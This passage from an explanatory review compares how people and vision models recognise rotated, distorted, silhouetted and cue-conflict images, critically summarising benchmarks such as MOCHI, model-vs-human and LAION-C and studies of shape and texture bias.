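With unlimited time, people recognised rotated objects as well as upright ones, while the vision networks' accuracy fell by more than 30 percentage points. When people saw the images for only 40 milliseconds, they did about as badly as the networks. They scored 69.8%, but they had only two answers to choose from, so if they guessed at random whenever they didn't recognise an object, they recognised only about 40% of the rotated objects. The networks scored between 91% and 100% when the objects were tilted by only 10 degrees, so the artificial look of the pictures does not explain their errors.

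Besides giving people more time than the brief conditions, the unlimited condition had no mask, showed the two labels from the start, and used pictures people had already seen once. Comparing 40 with 150 milliseconds better isolates the effect of viewing time because only the duration changed, though different people took part. The extra 110 milliseconds raised accuracy on rotated objects by almost 19 points.

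Ollikka and colleagues discuss several ways the extra time could help. The brain may need this time to collect enough evidence from a noisy signal, or to pass the signal back and forth between visual areas. Eye movements and exchanges with other parts of the brain probably begin only after 150 milliseconds, so they could explain the last gain, from 88.4% to 98.9%, but not the first.

The choice of pictures put the networks at a disadvantage, because Noisy Student had misclassified almost half of the rotated pictures and networks tend to make the same mistakes. The five networks averaged 80.0% on the poses that Noisy Student recognised and 54.2% on those it got wrong. According to earlier work that the researchers cite, Noisy Student fails on only about 14.5% of random poses. Weighting the two averages by that rate gives a rough estimate of 76% for the five networks, still far below the 98.9%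 that people achieved.

The wrong labels also gave people an advantage because they came from a network's confusions, which were more likely to mislead another network than a person. A test fair to both would also include wrong labels that people had given after seeing an image briefly.

### Hurried people still make different mistakes

People at 40 milliseconds and the five networks had almost the same accuracy on rotated objects, so the cap on error consistency hardly matters here. With only two answer options, two observers who are both wrong on an image must have chosen the same label. Nobody saw all 96 rotated pictures, so the researchers combined the answers of three people at a time into one complete set. The networks' errors were significantly more consistent with one another than with people's errors.

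This alone could be due to noise in people's answers, since they often had to guess at 40 milliseconds. The poses that had fooled Noisy Student are better evidence. They lowered the five networks' accuracy by 26 points but did not significantly change people's accuracy, even at 40 milliseconds. If hurried people failed for the same reasons as the networks, these poses should have been harder for them too.

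After looking at individual mistakes, Ollikka and colleagues conclude that hurried people rely more on overall structure and networks more on detail. All five networks called a rotated stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, while most people who saw it for 40 milliseconds got it right. People often mistook jellyfish for lampshades, which have a similar outline, while the networks recognized the jellyfish, possibly from the pattern on their bodies. Ollikka and colleagues acknowledge that a proper test of their conclusion would have to change an object's texture without changing its structure.

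### Why Gemini did better

Gemini 1.5 was the only model whose accuracy on rotated objects was close to that of people with unlimited time. One possible reason is that VLMs, like people, receive the two labels with the picture and can check each label against it. The vision networks score the picture without receiving the two labels, and researchers compare the scores for those labels afterwards. But GPT-4o and Claude also received the labels and did less well. Gemini may have been trained on more pictures of rotated objects, or on these very objects, which were available online. Google had not published enough about its training to show whether it was.

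The wording of the question also affected the scores. On the poses that had fooled Noisy Student, a different prompt lowered Gemini's accuracy from 95% to 91% and raised GPT-4o's from 76% to 78%. The researchers counted any reply outside the two options as wrong, so a model could lose points for the format of its answer even if it had recognized the object. They also left the VLMs out of the error consistency analysis, so Gemini's result shows that it was robust to unusual poses, but not that it made human-like errors.

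These VLMs date from 2023 and 2024. Tests from 2026 show that newer systems can still find other spatial tasks difficult. *VIEW2SPACE* (2026) asks questions about scenes shown from a few different positions. On its multiple-choice questions, GPT-5 scored 59.9%, five people averaged 89.9%, and guessing would score 28.6%. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) found that people led on nine of 13 tasks. On one task about the distribution of colours, people scored 93.3% and the best of four frontier systems scored 6.0%, but on another task the best model beat people by 26.7 points. Neither test asks for the name of a rotated object, so a newer VLM could do well on Ollikka's pictures and still fail these tests.

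### Matching shapes without naming them

*Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models* (Bonnen, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses a task without object names. In each trial of its benchmark, MOCHI, the observer sees three pictures, two of the same object from different viewpoints and one of another object, and picks the odd one out. Some objects are familiar, such as chairs, and others are invented shapes without names. More than 500 people completed 35,000 trials on about 2,000 sets of pictures.

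People averaged 78%, while the best model, the largest version of the image network DINOv2, reached 44%. On this scale, 0% is the score expected from guessing and 100% is a perfect score. With three pictures to choose from, these scores correspond to raw accuracies of about 85% and 63%.

People answered more slowly on difficult trials, with a correlation of −0.52 between accuracy and reaction time, and they tended to take longer on the trials that DINOv2 got wrong. A person can keep looking at a picture, whereas a network performs the same number of steps on every one. Eye-movement recordings showed that different people looked at much the same parts of an object, but the parts that DINOv2 weighted most predicted their gaze no better than chance.

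DINOv2 turns each picture into a list of numbers, so researchers need a rule that converts three such lists into a choice of the odd one out. A 2024 study trained a small classifier to judge whether two lists came from the same object, because this method gave the best results. The second-largest DINOv2 scored 40% with it. In a 2026 study, the same network scored only 28.5% with a simpler rule that picked the least similar picture. The two studies averaged their results differently, so the rule may not explain the whole gap, but a low score from one rule is weak evidence that the network lacks the information needed for the task.

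### The 2026 claim of human-level shape perception

That study, *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026), tested networks with a different kind of training. The networks receive several pictures of the same scene from different positions and learn to predict where each camera stood and how far away each visible point is. One of them, VGGT, also estimates how precise its distances are, and its confidence tends to be high when two pictures show the same surfaces. The researchers therefore gave it the three MOCHI pictures two at a time and took the one with the least confident pairings as the odd one out. They did not train it on the task.

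VGGT scored 83.0% and people 78.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. This overturns the 2024 result that people outperform all models on this benchmark by a wide margin. It supports the title's broader claim less well. Of the four multi-view networks tested, only VGGT reached the human level, so multi-view learning can evidently lead to such accuracy but does not guarantee it.

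The researchers also sorted the trials into 30 groups by VGGT's confidence. Human accuracy rose from 63.0% in the least confident group to 92.5% in the most confident one, which shows that similar trials are difficult for people and VGGT. This test is less strict than error consistency because it compares averages over groups of trials.

To compare VGGT with human reaction times, the researchers found the earliest of its 24 layers at which the correct answer could be read and after which it no longer changed. People took about 3.2 seconds on trials that VGGT solved in early layers and up to 4.2 seconds on those it solved in late layers. Across groups of trials, the correlation between this layer and reaction time was 0.80. After the researchers corrected for VGGT's confidence, the correlation was only 0.16, which corresponds to less than 3% of the variation.

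Bonnen and colleagues caution that the link may reflect shared difficulty rather than a shared method. People move their eyes from one picture to another and see sharply only where they look, whereas VGGT processes whole pictures in one pass. VGGT also learned from exact distances, which human eyes do not supply. The odd-one-out task does not require naming objects, so a network could match people on it and still label photographs quite differently.

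## Distorted images and the problem of comparing difficulty

Researchers can also make objects harder to name by distorting photographs, increasing the distortion in steps to see where people and models begin to fail. Different kinds of distortion are harder to compare. Blur width is measured in pixels and contrast as a percentage, so the settings don't show whether a given blur is as severe as a given loss of contrast. If a model's errors resemble people's on blurred images but not on low-contrast ones, the cause may be the kind of distortion or a difference in difficulty between the two sets of images.

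### What common distortions remove

The methods that Geirhos and colleagues used in 2018 are typical. Most start with a greyscale photograph in which every pixel has a value between 0 (black) and 1 (white).

Lowering the contrast moves every value towards the middle grey. At a contrast of $c$, a pixel with the value $x$ becomes

$$x' = c\,x + \frac{1-c}{2}$$

At 10% contrast, black becomes 0.45 and white becomes 0.55. The edges stay in place, but the brightness difference across each one shrinks to a tenth.

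Uniform noise adds a separate random number between $-w$ and $w$ to each pixel. The researchers first lowered the contrast to 30%, so the photograph's values lay between 0.35 and 0.65. At $w$ = 0.35, the noise can change a pixel by more than that entire range. It obscures fine detail most, because the random changes largely cancel out over a wide area. Salt-and-pepper noise turns a random share of the pixels completely black or white.

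Blur, or low-pass filtering, replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. It removes fur, print and sharp edges but keeps large patches of light and dark. It is called low-pass because an image can be treated as a sum of broad and fine wave patterns, and the filter lets through only the broad ones, which have low frequencies. High-pass filtering subtracts a blurred copy from the original and adds a uniform grey, so thin outlines and fine texture remain while the shading of larger areas disappears.

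Widening the blur makes the low-pass filter stronger and the high-pass filter weaker. The strongest low-pass filter in these experiments had a blur width of 40 pixels, and the strongest high-pass filter had a width of 0.4 pixels.

Phase scrambling keeps the strength of each wave pattern that makes up an image but shifts the pattern's light and dark bands by a random amount, up to 180 degrees in either direction at the strongest setting. Edges appear only where many waves line up, so the image loses its contours but keeps its mix of coarse and fine detail.

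### Training on one kind of noise did not help with another

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with three CNNs (VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152) on twelve kinds of degraded image. They changed the contrast, added uniform noise, filtered the images, scrambled their phases, removed or reversed the colours, rotated the images, and gave them all the same average mix of coarse and fine detail (power equalisation). They also used three versions of the eidolon distortion, which disarranges the parts of a picture by an adjustable amount. People completed 82,880 trials, with five or six participants in most experiments.

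People and networks did about equally well when the images' colours were removed or reversed. People did better on every other distortion. Their lead was small with low contrast, power equalisation and phase scrambling, and larger with uniform noise, both filters, rotation and eidolons.

As the images got worse, the networks also gave a few answers far too often. ResNet-152 classified almost every image with strong uniform noise as a bottle, and most images with strong phase scrambling as a dog or a bird. The researchers measured this with the entropy of each observer's answers, which is 4 bits if the answers are spread equally over all 16 categories and 0 if they are all the same. People continued to use the categories fairly evenly. The networks' probabilities were also a poor warning of failure, because they became more concentrated again at some of the strongest levels of uniform noise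 and eidolon distortion.

All three networks had learned from clean photographs, so the researchers next trained networks on distorted ones. They used a version of ResNet-50 with 16 categories and trained a separate copy on each distortion. Each copy easily beat people on the distortion it had learned. But the copy trained on salt-and-pepper noise did little better than guessing on uniform noise, and vice versa. The researchers had no human data for salt-and-pepper noise, though they note that the two kinds of noise look much alike to people.

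More varied training didn't solve the problem. Two further networks were each trained on eight kinds of image, with one of the two kinds of noise left out, and did well on all eight. On the missing noise, they scored between 11% and 14%. Guessing gives about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%. A network's accuracy on a distortion is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it was trained on that distortion.

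### More data closed the accuracy gap but not the error gap

The 2018 experiments gave each participant a different random selection of images, so researchers could compare average accuracy but not errors on individual images. For their 2021 benchmark, model-vs-human, Geirhos and colleagues repeated the twelve experiments and showed the same images to several people. They added sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, images with conflicting shape and texture, and photographs repainted in the style of a painting. The benchmark contains 17 datasets with 85,120 human trials.

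Of the 52 models, 24 were standard CNNs trained on ImageNet. The others differed in architecture, training objective or number of training images. The number of training images had the largest effect on accuracy. Standard networks trained on between 14 million and 940 million images, instead of ImageNet's roughly one million, came close to human accuracy or exceeded it. Architecture also affected accuracy, as vision transformers trained only on ImageNet did better than standard CNNs. The largest vision transformer, which was trained on 14 million images, was more accurate than people on average.

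Other changes helped less. Eight networks learned without labels (self-supervised learning) by treating altered copies of a photograph as the same image, and most were no more robust than standard networks. The three that used SimCLR did well on noisy, low-contrast and high-pass images, but ordinary networks trained with labels and the same alterations did equally well, so the gain came from the alterations rather than the absence of labels. The more strongly networks were trained to resist adversarial perturbations, the more vulnerable they became to random distortions.

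On five of the seventeen datasets (sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, conflicting cues and blur), people were more accurate than most models, and the more accurate models also made more human-like errors, as measured by error consistency. On the other twelve, the best models were more accurate than people, and the more accurate models did not make more human-like errors.

Part of this pattern could arise because a difference in accuracy between people and a model limits their error consistency. If people are right on 80% of the images, the limit rises from 0.29 for a model that is right on 40% to 0.74 for one that is right on 70%. If people are right on only 60%, the limit falls from 0.89 for a model with 65% accuracy to 0.29 for one with 90%. The split between the datasets is therefore weak evidence that models learned more human-like strategies for sketches than for, say, noise.

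Geirhos and colleagues suspected that most models make similar errors because they learn the same shortcuts from the same images. They tested this by changing either the architecture or the training images. On the repainted photographs, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, both trained on ImageNet, had an error consistency of 0.56. Two copies of ResNet-50, one trained on ImageNet and the other on repainted ImageNet photographs, reached only 0.09. This low score would be partly expected if the second copy was much more accurate on the kind of images it had trained on. On silhouettes, which neither copy had trained on, the two scores were close, at 0.71 and 0.67.

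The researchers also investigated why CLIP, the model trained on images with text, made the most human-like errors. To test whether its labels were better than ImageNet's, they had CLIP relabel the ImageNet photographs and trained ResNet-50 on the new labels, but this made the network no more robust. A version of CLIP built on ResNet-50 instead of a vision transformer also did poorly. The researchers therefore attribute CLIP's results to the combination of its training method and its architecture.

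### Web images made the old tests familiar

Another problem is that low-contrast photographs may not be OOD for a model like CLIP. Geirhos and colleagues thought it unlikely that CLIP's training set included eidolons, but it probably included plenty of greyscale and low-contrast pictures.

The problem is worse for ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. It became the standard test of robustness to distortions. It applies noise, blur, weather effects such as snow, and digital damage such as pixelation to ImageNet's validation photographs, at five levels of severity. If a network was trained on images from the web, its training data already included foggy and badly compressed photographs.

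Li and colleagues looked for such pictures in LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, and easily found examples that resembled the ImageNet-C distortions. They then designed LAION-C, with six distortions that they considered too artificial to be common on the web. To check that these were less familiar, they passed images from each collection through a CLIP network and calculated the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the average and spread of the network's internal activity for two sets of images. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

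They also take models' lower accuracy on LAION-C as a sign that it is further from the models' training distribution. This is weaker evidence, because a distortion that erased the object would also lower accuracy. To show that the images still contained usable information, they trained a large vision transformer on more than 336,000 images with the same distortions. Its accuracy on the strongest version of the vertical lines rose from 19% to 90%. The researchers warn that the network probably learned cues that people don't use, so the result doesn't show that a person could learn to recognise the objects.

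Models also rank somewhat differently on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C. Across 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.66. If there are no ties, this means about one in six pairs of models is in the opposite order.

### People and models on LAION-C

The six distortions interfere with different parts of recognition. Mosaics and stickers add small pictures of other things, so an observer has to ignore them and use the whole image. The "glitched" distortion shifts blocks of the image sideways and pulls its colour channels apart. Vertical lines destroy texture. Geometric shapes cover 62% of the object even at the mildest level, so the observer has to fill in the hidden parts. A checkerboard of brighter and darker squares tests how well the observer adjusts to local lighting.

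The 19 participants saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose one of 16 categories. The viewing time was over twelve times the 200 milliseconds used in the earlier experiments, so a brief view cannot explain why people did worse. Practice trials used other distortions so that participants would not learn the tested ones in advance. Each participant saw 300 images with one distortion and 300 with another, so only about six people saw each distortion.

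The accuracies below are averages over all five severity levels. The last column gives the highest score on each distortion among 18 models, so its scores come from several models.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Brightness checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
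| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |

The best single model overall, a large vision transformer called EVA, averaged 67.5%. Li and colleagues give 55.2% for the best human observer and 47.0% for the average one, but the 55.2% is the average of the best human scores on the six distortions, so no one person achieved it. EVA's whole lead over that figure came from the checkerboard, shapes and stickers. It scored below the best person on mosaics, vertical lines and glitched images, and on mosaics it was also two points below the average person.

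Two general-purpose VLMs from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, averaged 54.1% and 50.2% accuracy. They were a little more accurate than the average person but made some strange errors. When GPT-4o failed on images with stickers, it typically named something in the stickers instead of the subject of the larger picture. ResNet-50, trained only on ImageNet, averaged 19.9%.

These results overturn the 2018 finding that people cope better with unfamiliar distortions, at least for the best models and for average accuracy. They are weaker evidence about whether models make human-like errors. Every participant saw different images, so each image has only one human answer, and the error consistency between two people, which would serve as a ceiling for the models, can't be measured. Error consistency between people and models reached about 0.4, which would be low if two people typically reached 0.7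 on these images but high if they reached only 0.45.

### Measuring a distortion by its effect on people

LAION-C has severity levels from 1 to 5, but level 3 of one distortion may be much harder than level 3 of another. Hendrycks and Dietterich had dealt with this in ImageNet-C by adjusting scores for the errors of a reference network, but the adjusted scores depend on that network's particular weaknesses. In 2026, Xu and colleagues proposed using people as the reference instead. They reanalysed 14 of the 17 model-vs-human datasets and scored each distortion at each strength by how far it lowered human accuracy.

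They first convert each participant's accuracy $a$ into a logit:

$$l = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

An accuracy of 50% has a logit of 0, and higher accuracies have positive logits. The logit scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%, where accuracies bunch together because they can't go past those limits. A drop from 95% to 90% lowers the logit by 0.75, while a drop from 55% to 50% lowers it by 0.20. The first drop doubles the number of errors, so it makes sense to count it as larger.

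The next step is to average the participants' logits for the distorted images and subtract the average for undistorted ones. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation for the undistorted images gives a measure called Glass's delta:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_{\text{distorted}} - \bar{l}_{\text{undistorted}}}{s_{\text{undistorted}}}$$

Suppose accuracy falls from 95% to 70% and the standard deviation of the undistorted logits is 0.5. The logits are ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85, a difference of −2.10. Dividing this by 0.5 gives a score of about −4.2, which means the distortion lowered performance by about 4.2 times the typical variation between people on clear images.

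Other measures of this kind also include the variation on the distorted images in the divisor. If a distortion affected some people much more than others, the larger divisor would make it look milder. Glass's delta avoids this by using the same divisor for every distortion.

The real reference consists of 28 accuracies on undistorted images, with an average logit of 2.14 and a standard deviation of 0.28. The average corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%. On this scale, different levels of accuracy would give the following scores:

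| Accuracy on distorted images | Logit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.39 | −2.7 |
| 70% | 0.85 | −4.6 |
| 50% | 0 | −7.6 |
| 20% | −1.39 | −12.6 |
| 6.25% (guessing) | −2.71 | −17.3 |

The scale lets researchers match distortions by difficulty even when they look nothing alike. For example, a blur with a width of 5 pixels, a high-pass filter with a width of 1 pixel and the first kind of eidolon at strength 8 were about equally hard for people.

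### Four ranges of difficulty

Xu and colleagues fitted several overlapping bell curves to the scores to sort them into groups. Four groups scored best on two standard criteria, which reward a close fit but penalise extra curves. The *reference* range contains undistorted and very mildly distorted images. People are moderately less accurate in the *near-OOD* range, much less accurate in the *far-OOD* range, and no better than guessing in the *extreme-OOD* range. OOD here again refers to human difficulty.

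The extreme range includes images at 1% contrast and images with a blur of 40 pixels. The researchers left this range out when they compared models with people, because people's errors there had almost nothing in common. When two people are guessing, their answers match only by chance, so a model's failure to match either of them is not evidence that it processes images differently from people. Including these images would pull every model's score towards zero and make division by the human-human ceiling unreliable.

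People's errors also changed between the two middle ranges. In the near-OOD range, participants tended to fail on the same images and often chose the same wrong label, as if the distorted image resembled that category. In the far-OOD range, they shared fewer errors, and agreement on the wrong label fell faster than agreement on which images were hard.

Which categories people confused also depended more on difficulty than on the kind of distortion. Class-level error divergence was lower between conditions in the same difficulty range than between those in different ranges, with an effect size of −0.60. For conditions with the same kind of distortion, the effect was only −0.16. This supports comparing mild blur with mild noise rather than averaging over all strengths of blur. The researchers caution that some of the similarity in the near-OOD range could be chance, because accurate observers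 make few errors to compare.

### The ranking of models changes with difficulty

Xu and colleagues then ranked their 31 models separately in the near-OOD and far-OOD ranges, using one strength of each distortion per range. The score was again the average of error consistency and misclassification agreement, relative to the human-human ceiling.

VLMs were the most consistent family, with high scores in both ranges of distortion. On the milder distortions, VLMs and CNNs made errors more like people's than ViTs did. On the severe ones, VLMs and ViTs scored about the same and CNNs scored lowest. The paper's introduction gives the opposite order for CNNs and ViTs, but the results and the abstract both support the order given here.

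The ranking did not hold for every distortion. ViTs beat CNNs on mild blur, for example, and CNNs stayed competitive at severely reduced contrast. Under severe blur and severe uniform noise, however, CNNs' error consistency with people was close to zero. Xu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that CNNs depend more on texture, which mild distortions leave partly intact and severe ones remove.

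The low rank of CNNs on severe distortions may also reflect how often they fail, as well as which images they fail on. The scale matches distortions by how hard they are for people, but matched distortions can still differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. Suppose that people recognise half of the images at some level of blur, while a CNN recognises 10% and a ViT 40%. The CNN's error consistency with people cannot exceed 0.2, whereas the ViT's could reach 0.8.

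The comparison between model families also has problems. The researchers counted EfficientNet, a CNN, as a ViT, and it had learned from more images than most of the others in its group. The VLMs were trained on different images as well as on captions, so their advantage may not come from language. The statistical tests treated every model as independent, even though the paper shows that closely related models, such as two versions of VGG, tend to make similar errors. This makes the differences between families look more certain than they are.

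Each distorted condition had only four participants, so the human-human ceiling is based on six pairs of people. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, and a longer view would probably move some distortions into an easier range. The far-OOD range is the least certain of the four because few of the tested distortion strengths fell into it, and testing more could shift its boundaries.

Most of the models were also several years old by 2026. None belonged to the EVA family, which had outperformed people on LAION-C, so the rankings do not show whether the most robust ViTs make human-like errors on severely distorted images.

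## Separating shape from texture

Most distortions damage an object's shape and texture together, so a model's failure on them does not show which one it relies on. A more direct test uses pictures in which the shape and texture come from different objects. For example, a program can repaint a photograph of a cat with the wrinkled grey skin of an elephant. Most people still call the picture a cat, while a classifier that answers "elephant" has relied on the texture.

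### The cue-conflict test

Researchers call these pictures cue-conflict images because two cues, or pieces of evidence about the category, point to different answers. They count how often an observer names the category of the shape and how often that of the texture. Shape bias is the share of these decisions that follow the shape:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape decisions}}{\text{shape decisions} + \text{texture decisions}}$$

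Suppose network A labels 160 cue-conflict images, choosing from 16 categories. It names the shape 32 times, the texture 96 times and something else 32 times. Its shape bias is 32 / (32 + 96), or 25%. The calculation leaves out the 32 other answers, such as "clock" for the cat with elephant skin, so very different observers can get similar scores.

| Observer | Shape | Texture | Neither | Shape bias |
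|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 32 | 96 | 32 | 25% |
| Network B | 8 | 24 | 128 | 25% |
| Random guessing | 10 | 10 | 140 | 50% |

Networks A and B have the same shape bias, although B's answers matched neither the shape nor the texture on 80% of the images. Random guessing would have a higher shape bias than either network. A shape bias is therefore hard to interpret without the share of answers that matched neither cue.

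Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced the test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018, presented at a conference in 2019). People mostly named the shape, but four networks leaned towards the texture label, as Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019) describes. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) puts the human preference for shape at about 95% and reports that standard networks such as ResNet-50 typically prefer the texture on 70% to 80% of trials.

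Geirhos and colleagues proposed that CNNs rely more on texture than on overall shape, whereas many researchers had assumed that the networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole objects. They pointed out that networks limited to small patches of an image can still do well on ImageNet. One such network, BagNet-33, combines evidence from patches no more than 33 pixels wide and labels 61% of ImageNet photographs correctly. The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte told Quanta Magazine that networks pick up texture more easily because far more pixels carry texture than lie on an object's boundary, and because a network's first layers detect small local features.

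Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, filled 40 silhouettes with the textures of other objects, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball. They had VGG-19, a standard CNN, choose from all 1,000 ImageNet categories. Its first choice matched the shape in five images, the texture in four and neither in 31. The usual formula for shape bias counts only the nine images in which the network named one of the two objects. It gives 5/9, or 56%, which suggests a slight preference for shape but leaves out more than three quarters of the images.

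The researchers also compared the probabilities that VGG-19 gave to the two correct labels, even when neither ranked first. The texture label had the higher probability for 23 images and the shape label for 17. The shape label had the higher probability for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects but only three of the 20 animals.

### Contour, outline and the arrangement of parts

"Shape" covers several properties that a network could use separately. Local contour is the path of a short stretch of edge, such as the pointed tip of a cat's ear. The global outline is the object's whole boundary. The arrangement of parts is the position of the head, legs and tail relative to one another. Redrawing a smooth outline with a jagged line changes the local contour everywhere but leaves the global outline nearly the same. Cutting a silhouette into pieces and shuffling them preserves most of the local contour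 but destroys the outline and the arrangement of parts.

The cue-conflict test doesn't separate these properties. If a network classifies the cat with elephant skin as a cat because of the tips of the cat's ears, the test counts that as a shape decision, just as it would if the network had used the whole outline.

Earlier evidence for shape perception in networks has the same problem. In *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) found that networks trained on photographs could predict people's judgements of shape in several standard sets of images. The networks were also sensitive to properties that are important in theories of human recognition, such as whether two edges are parallel. Networks in the study classified about 40% of silhouettes correctly. But a network could pick up parallel edges, and recognise some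 silhouettes, from local contour alone.

Baker and colleagues tried to separate local contour from global shape. They tested AlexNet and VGG-19, which could not classify glass figurines or outline drawings but did recognise some black silhouettes. The researchers then altered silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly. When they scrambled the parts, human accuracy fell to 28%, but the networks gave the same labels as before. When they changed the local contour but kept the overall shape, people had no difficulty, but the networks no longer classified the objects correctly. The researchers concluded that the networks had access to local edge relations but not to global shape.

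The scrambled silhouettes are stronger evidence than the altered contours. The researchers had picked silhouettes that the networks classified correctly, so almost any change could only lower accuracy, and the altered contours may have lowered it partly because they were unfamiliar. Neither effect can explain why the networks gave the same answers after the parts were rearranged.

Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, studied the arrangement of parts. They cut animal silhouettes across the middle, flipped the lower half and rejoined the halves. Elder calls the results "Frankensteins", which he describes in a York University announcement as objects "taken apart and put back together the wrong way around". The change made the animals harder for people to recognise but had little effect on the networks.

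A network that calls a Frankenstein bear a bear has not really made a mistake, since no other animal fits better. But unlike people, it classifies the bear just as well when the parts are wrongly arranged. As Doshi and colleagues point out, the method also does not work for symmetrical silhouettes, which look the same after the flip, and solid black shapes can hide small changes in arrangement. A stricter test would use pictures that a network can classify correctly only by using the arrangement.

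### Silhouettes, crosses and broken outlines

The networks in these early studies were mostly CNNs trained on ImageNet. In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues published a comparison of more than 200 networks of many designs in *iScience*. dpa-AFX's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* ("AI has serious weaknesses in recognising shapes") reports that the researchers altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes, and others became patches of texture, such as fur, without an outline. A third kind was filled with rows of small objects, which kept the internal details but removed the usual large outline.

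A silhouette or a patch of fur tests how well an observer can use one cue when the other is missing, whereas a cue-conflict image makes the observer choose between cues. No network matched the human pattern of accuracy across all conditions, and the networks consistently did worse than people when only the overall shape was available. VLMs had more human-like accuracy overall than networks trained on images alone, but they lost this advantage when the researchers disrupted the overall shape or presented it in isolation. The dpa-AFX report gives the order of these results but no percentages, so we can't tell from it how large the gaps are.

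In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of objects and animals with small crosses. People still named the objects easily, but most of the models failed, as Deutschlandfunk (2026) also reports. They labelled cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window screens or chain mail. All three labels are ImageNet categories and fit a picture full of crosses reasonably well. If the models chose from ImageNet's full list, they may have been able to detect the outlines but given more weight to the crosses. Limiting the answers to the experiment's 48 categories would help show whether the models could detect the outlines.

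People can also recognise an object when much of its outline is missing. They group separate pieces of edge that line up into one contour, a process called contour integration. Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, tested this in 50 people and 1,038 networks. They broke black-and-white outlines of objects such as bananas and shovels into fragments, and observers chose from 12 categories. Some fragments were short lines that followed the direction of the contour, and others were dots with no direction.

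People and networks identified the original colour photographs perfectly. On the fragmented outlines, human accuracy ranged from about 20% to 80%, depending on how much of the contour remained. Most networks scored only slightly above the 8% expected from guessing, regardless of how many fragments they were shown, and none came close to human accuracy. Some networks, like people, did better when the fragments were lines rather than dots, which suggests that they partly used the fragments' direction.

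The procedure gave people an advantage because they saw the most fragmented version of a picture first and then more complete ones until they recognised it, so they could build on what they had already seen. This advantage can't explain why they also did better than the networks on the first version. Some networks also struggled with complete outlines, so part of their difficulty came from the lack of colour and surface detail rather than from the gaps. Still, networks can evidently classify photographs perfectly without contour integration.

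Doshi (2025) found that standard CNNs trained to recognise objects do not integrate contours as people do, but that further training can teach them to.

### Shading and three-dimensional shape

Filling an object's silhouette with a new texture removes both its original surface and the shading that shows how the object curves towards or away from the viewer. Networks might seem biased towards texture partly because the test removes this information about shape.

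Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, tested this with 100 computer models of objects from ten categories, such as elephants, mugs and telephones. They rendered each object from 12 directions and applied each of 100 textures to every view, which gave 120,000 images. In one version, the texture followed the object's shading and the shadows its parts cast on one another, while in the other it filled a flat silhouette.

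Three differently trained copies of ResNet-50 and two transformers, ViT and SWIN, labelled both versions. The researchers told 125 students to name the shape in one block of trials and the texture in another.

| Answers | Flat silhouette | With shading |
|---|---|---|
| Networks: shape | 35% | 46% |
| Networks: texture | 27% | 19% |
| Networks: neither | 38% | 35% |
| People told to name the shape | 87% | 92% |
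| People told to name the texture | 56% | about 58% |

Shading helped the networks more than it helped people, and raised the networks' average shape bias from 56% to 70%. Even so, the networks' answers matched neither the shape nor the texture on more than a third of the images.

The human and network figures come from different tasks. A person told to name the shape can ignore the texture, but the networks received no instruction and gave one answer per image. Cutler and colleagues argue that this difference can't explain the gap. Even if every texture answer counted as a shape answer, the networks would reach only about 62% on the flat silhouettes, compared with 87% for people.

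A later experiment in the same study suggests that this argument is wrong to assume a network would have named the shape only on the images where it named one of the two cues. The researchers retrained only the final layer of ViT to name shapes, using the shaded images. This changes only how the network weighs the features it already computes, and is perhaps the closest equivalent to instructing a person. ViT's accuracy on shaded images rose from 62% to 97.7%, above the 92% for people. On flat silhouettes, which it had not seen in training, it scored 83.4%, close to the 87% for people.

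The retrained network had its own advantage, because it was tested on the same 100 objects it was trained on. It may have learned those particular outlines rather than what makes an outline look like an elephant. Still, the result shows that ViT already computed enough shape information to tell these objects apart, but used it poorly in its original answers.

In a second experiment, shading helped people only when they saw an object from an unusual angle. They named the shape in 95% of images from typical angles, such as an elephant from the side, with or without shading. At unusual angles, such as from behind, shading raised their accuracy from 85% to 94%. Networks gained more from shading at typical angles (12 percentage points) than at unusual ones (8 points). Cutler and colleagues infer that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional structure, while networks treat it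 as another surface pattern that resembles their training images.

The human half of this contrast is less clear because people were already 95% accurate at typical angles, which left little room for shading to help. The networks' smaller gain at unusual angles is better evidence, because they still made many errors on those images.

### Rearranging the same pieces

Doshi and colleagues devised a test that a network can pass only by using the arrangement of parts. Each of their visual anagrams consists of 16 square pieces that form one animal in one order and a different animal in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. Because both pictures contain the same pieces, a network cannot identify the animal from the pieces alone.

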